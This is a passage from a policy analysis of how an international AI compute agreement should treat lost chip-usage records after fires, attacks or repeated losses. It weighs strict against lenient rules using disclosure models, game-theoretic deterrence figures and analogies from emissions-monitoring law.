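*Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023) describes a 1981 result by Grossman and Milgrom that explains when such a rule is fair. Suppose every operator can prove exactly how its chips were used. Operators with no undeclared use will show their records to avoid being grouped with the rest. Those with a little undeclared use will then do the same, and so on, until only the worst offenders stay silent. The verifier can then assume the worst about any silent operator without harming honest ones.

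After a fire, some honest operators have no proof to show. Lipman also presents a 1985 model by Dye that covers this case. Let q be the chance that an operator still has its records, and suppose that undeclared use is spread evenly between zero and full capacity. Silent operators include those that have lost their records, whose undeclared use averages 50%, and those hiding records that look worse than the verifier's estimate for silence. If v is the average for this mixed group, the model gives:

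v = (1 − √(1 − q)) ÷ q

If there has been no disaster and the yearly loss rate is one in 2,000, q is 0.9995 and v is 98%, so counting the gap as full use is almost exactly right. If a confirmed fire has left only a 10% chance that any records survive, v falls to 51%, barely above the average for all operators. But if the operator had a tested off-site copy that should work 99% of the time, v is still 91% after the fire.

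Real operators probably do much less undeclared work than the example assumes, so the example is useful only for its general pattern, which is that missing records are most suspicious when they should have survived. An operator might try to avoid that suspicion by never making an off-site copy, which is another reason to treat a missing copy as a breach in itself.

#### The effect on honest victims

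With the starting figures used above, 89 of every 100 total losses are honest accidents, and the strict rule would penalise the operator for all of them. Suppose the example site lost 20 days of records and had to switch off its accelerators for 20 days to compensate. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, the lost computing time would be worth $48 million. That penalty may be reasonable for an operator that saved money by not keeping copies, but not for one whose copies failed despite regular testing.

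A charge of this kind suits a limit on total computation but works badly for a ban on single runs above a threshold. The example site can perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in twenty days, so counting them all as one run would automatically mean finding the operator in violation of a 10²⁵ limit. And if the operator had trained a forbidden model, switching off the accelerators would not remove the model.

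The strict rule creates a worse problem in war because it would reward an attacker. A state that bombed a rival's data centre would destroy the computers and also put the rival in breach of the agreement. When outside evidence confirms an attack, the agreement should waive the charge for records the attack could have destroyed, including copies the operator had placed according to the rules.

The duty to account for the gap should remain after an attack, as with Iran's uranium, because a state can exploit an attack just as an operator can exploit an accident.

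### Accepting every plausible loss

A lenient rule would accept any loss with a credible cause. It would protect honest victims and cost little to run, and states at war might find it easier to accept. But it would give operators little reason to pay for off-site copies, and an operator with something to hide would benefit from any real fire.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival powers and provides a way to estimate the damage. In Gan's illustrative example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances without an answer from its rival gets 3.2. If the rival detects the advance in time, both return to racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

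p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5

The solution is a detection probability p of about 32%. Suppose monitoring would detect 40% of secret advances, but a lenient rule lets a quarter of the countries it would have caught escape by reporting a disaster. The effective probability falls to 30%, and the expected payoff from cheating rises to 2.54, just above the payoff from compliance. A fairly small number of false excuses could therefore undo the deterrent.

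Slow decisions have a similar effect. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the sooner it catches up. Its rival has 12 months to respond at the start but only 5.7 months after two years. A 90-day investigation would use up a quarter of that time at the start and about half after two years. The deadline for a finding may need to shorten as the agreement ages.

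### Rules between strict and lenient

Air pollution regulators already have a compromise for missing data. Large power stations in the United States must measure their emissions every hour, and when a monitor fails, the operator must fill the gap with a substitute figure. Under the current rules, published in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the substitute gets harsher as the gap grows. If a sulphur dioxide monitor has been available at least 95% of the time, the operator fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours before and after it. For a longer gap, the figure must be at least the 90th percentile of the previous 720 hours of good data.

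According to J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Initial missing data procedures*, a station with no earlier data must use the highest concentration it could emit. This is equivalent to counting the gap in chip usage records as full use, but regulators reserve it for cases where they have nothing better.

The rules also make allowances for precautions and supporting evidence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) required no substitute figure if a backup monitor certified before the gap had recorded the missing period. J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Units with add on emission controls* allows a station whose monitor was available only 80% to 90% of the time to replace the default maximum if other readings show that its pollution controls were working properly.

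European rules leave more to judgement. Better Regulation's *Article 66 Treatment of data gaps for emissions reporting* reproduces a requirement to fill gaps with "conservative surrogate data". The accompanying chapter on *Verification* tells the verifier to check that an unapproved method does not underestimate emissions and that the operator's measures to prevent gaps are effective.

An agreement on AI chips could copy this structure. If an operator has tested copies of its records, a one-day gap might count as its average unexplained use from the surrounding weeks. A longer gap would count as a high percentile of past use, and a gap at a site with no reliable history would count as full use. Meter readings and recovered checkpoints would reduce the amount counted.

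A power station's emissions in the hours before a monitor fails are usually a good guide to its emissions during the gap, but past chip use is a less reliable guide because an operator planning a forbidden run could follow the rules until the gap began. For gaps large enough to hide a forbidden run, the verifier should therefore use past behaviour only if the electricity meter or another outside source supports it.

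### Repeated losses

Suppose the operator in the worked example, whose first loss had a 50% probability of being accidental, 10% of being exploited and 40% of being staged, loses the records at another site within a year. With 20 other sites, it had about a 1% chance of another accidental total loss in that time. If an operator that had staged one loss had a 10% chance of staging another, the second loss would change the probabilities for the first to 10% accidental, 2% exploited and 88% staged.

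If a shared battery defect raised the chance of another accident across the 20 sites to 10%, the same calculation would give 37%, 7% and 56%.

A second fire is weak evidence of whether the operator exploited the first, because an operator who exploits accidents has to wait for one to happen. But if, after each fire, the operator declares more machines destroyed than salvage teams can find, and the two counts used independent lists, an innocent explanation becomes much harder to believe.

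Several small gaps can also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest applying a penalty in part, or with some probability, so that nobody can build a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. Emissions rules have a similar effect because they assign harsher substitute values when a monitor is often unavailable. With a cap on excused gaps like the one in the CFE treaty, the verifier could count any gap beyond the cap as full use unless an attack caused it.

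### The cost of a false accusation

In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) treat false alarms and missed violations as separate errors. According to the foreword, a false alarm often harms both the inspector and the operator. False alarms can also weaken the incentive to obey. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) studies a nuclear facility that receives two surprise visits during a year and a thorough check at the end. If each visit misses half of all violations, then under their formula the penalty must be at least 50% of what an operator would gain from a full year of undetected violation.

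Suppose each visit also has a 20% chance of producing a false alarm, and an honest operator loses half of that yearly gain with each one. The penalty needed to deter violations rises to 62.5%, because an operator that obeys the rules can still lose from a false alarm. This exaggerates the effect somewhat, since only honest operators suffer false alarms in the model.

Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that inspectors can ignore false alarms when choosing the dates of visits. But they assume that inspectors can clear up each false alarm and carry on. If a fire destroys the only records, both sides may be unable to clear up an accusation.

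Under Gan's payoffs, if a country responds to a false finding by restarting its AI programme and its rival does the same, each country's payoff drops from 2.5 to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. If the finding is true, restarting gives the country 1.0 instead of the 0.6 it would get by waiting, a gain of 0.4. Restarting is worthwhile only if the chance that the finding is true exceeds 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.4), or 79%. Gan assumes that all findings are true, so this threshold is not part of the original model. The payoffs are also illustrative, and the threshold could be much higher or lower for a different agreement.

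In the worked example, the two dishonest explanations have a combined probability of 50%, which is well short of 79% even if dishonesty always meant a forbidden run. The verifier should report that it can't verify the missing period, give the number of accelerators still unaccounted for, and publish the range of probabilities with the assumptions behind them. It should then ask to inspect the operator's related sites, because finding even one missing accelerator running there would be stronger evidence than anything in the calculation.
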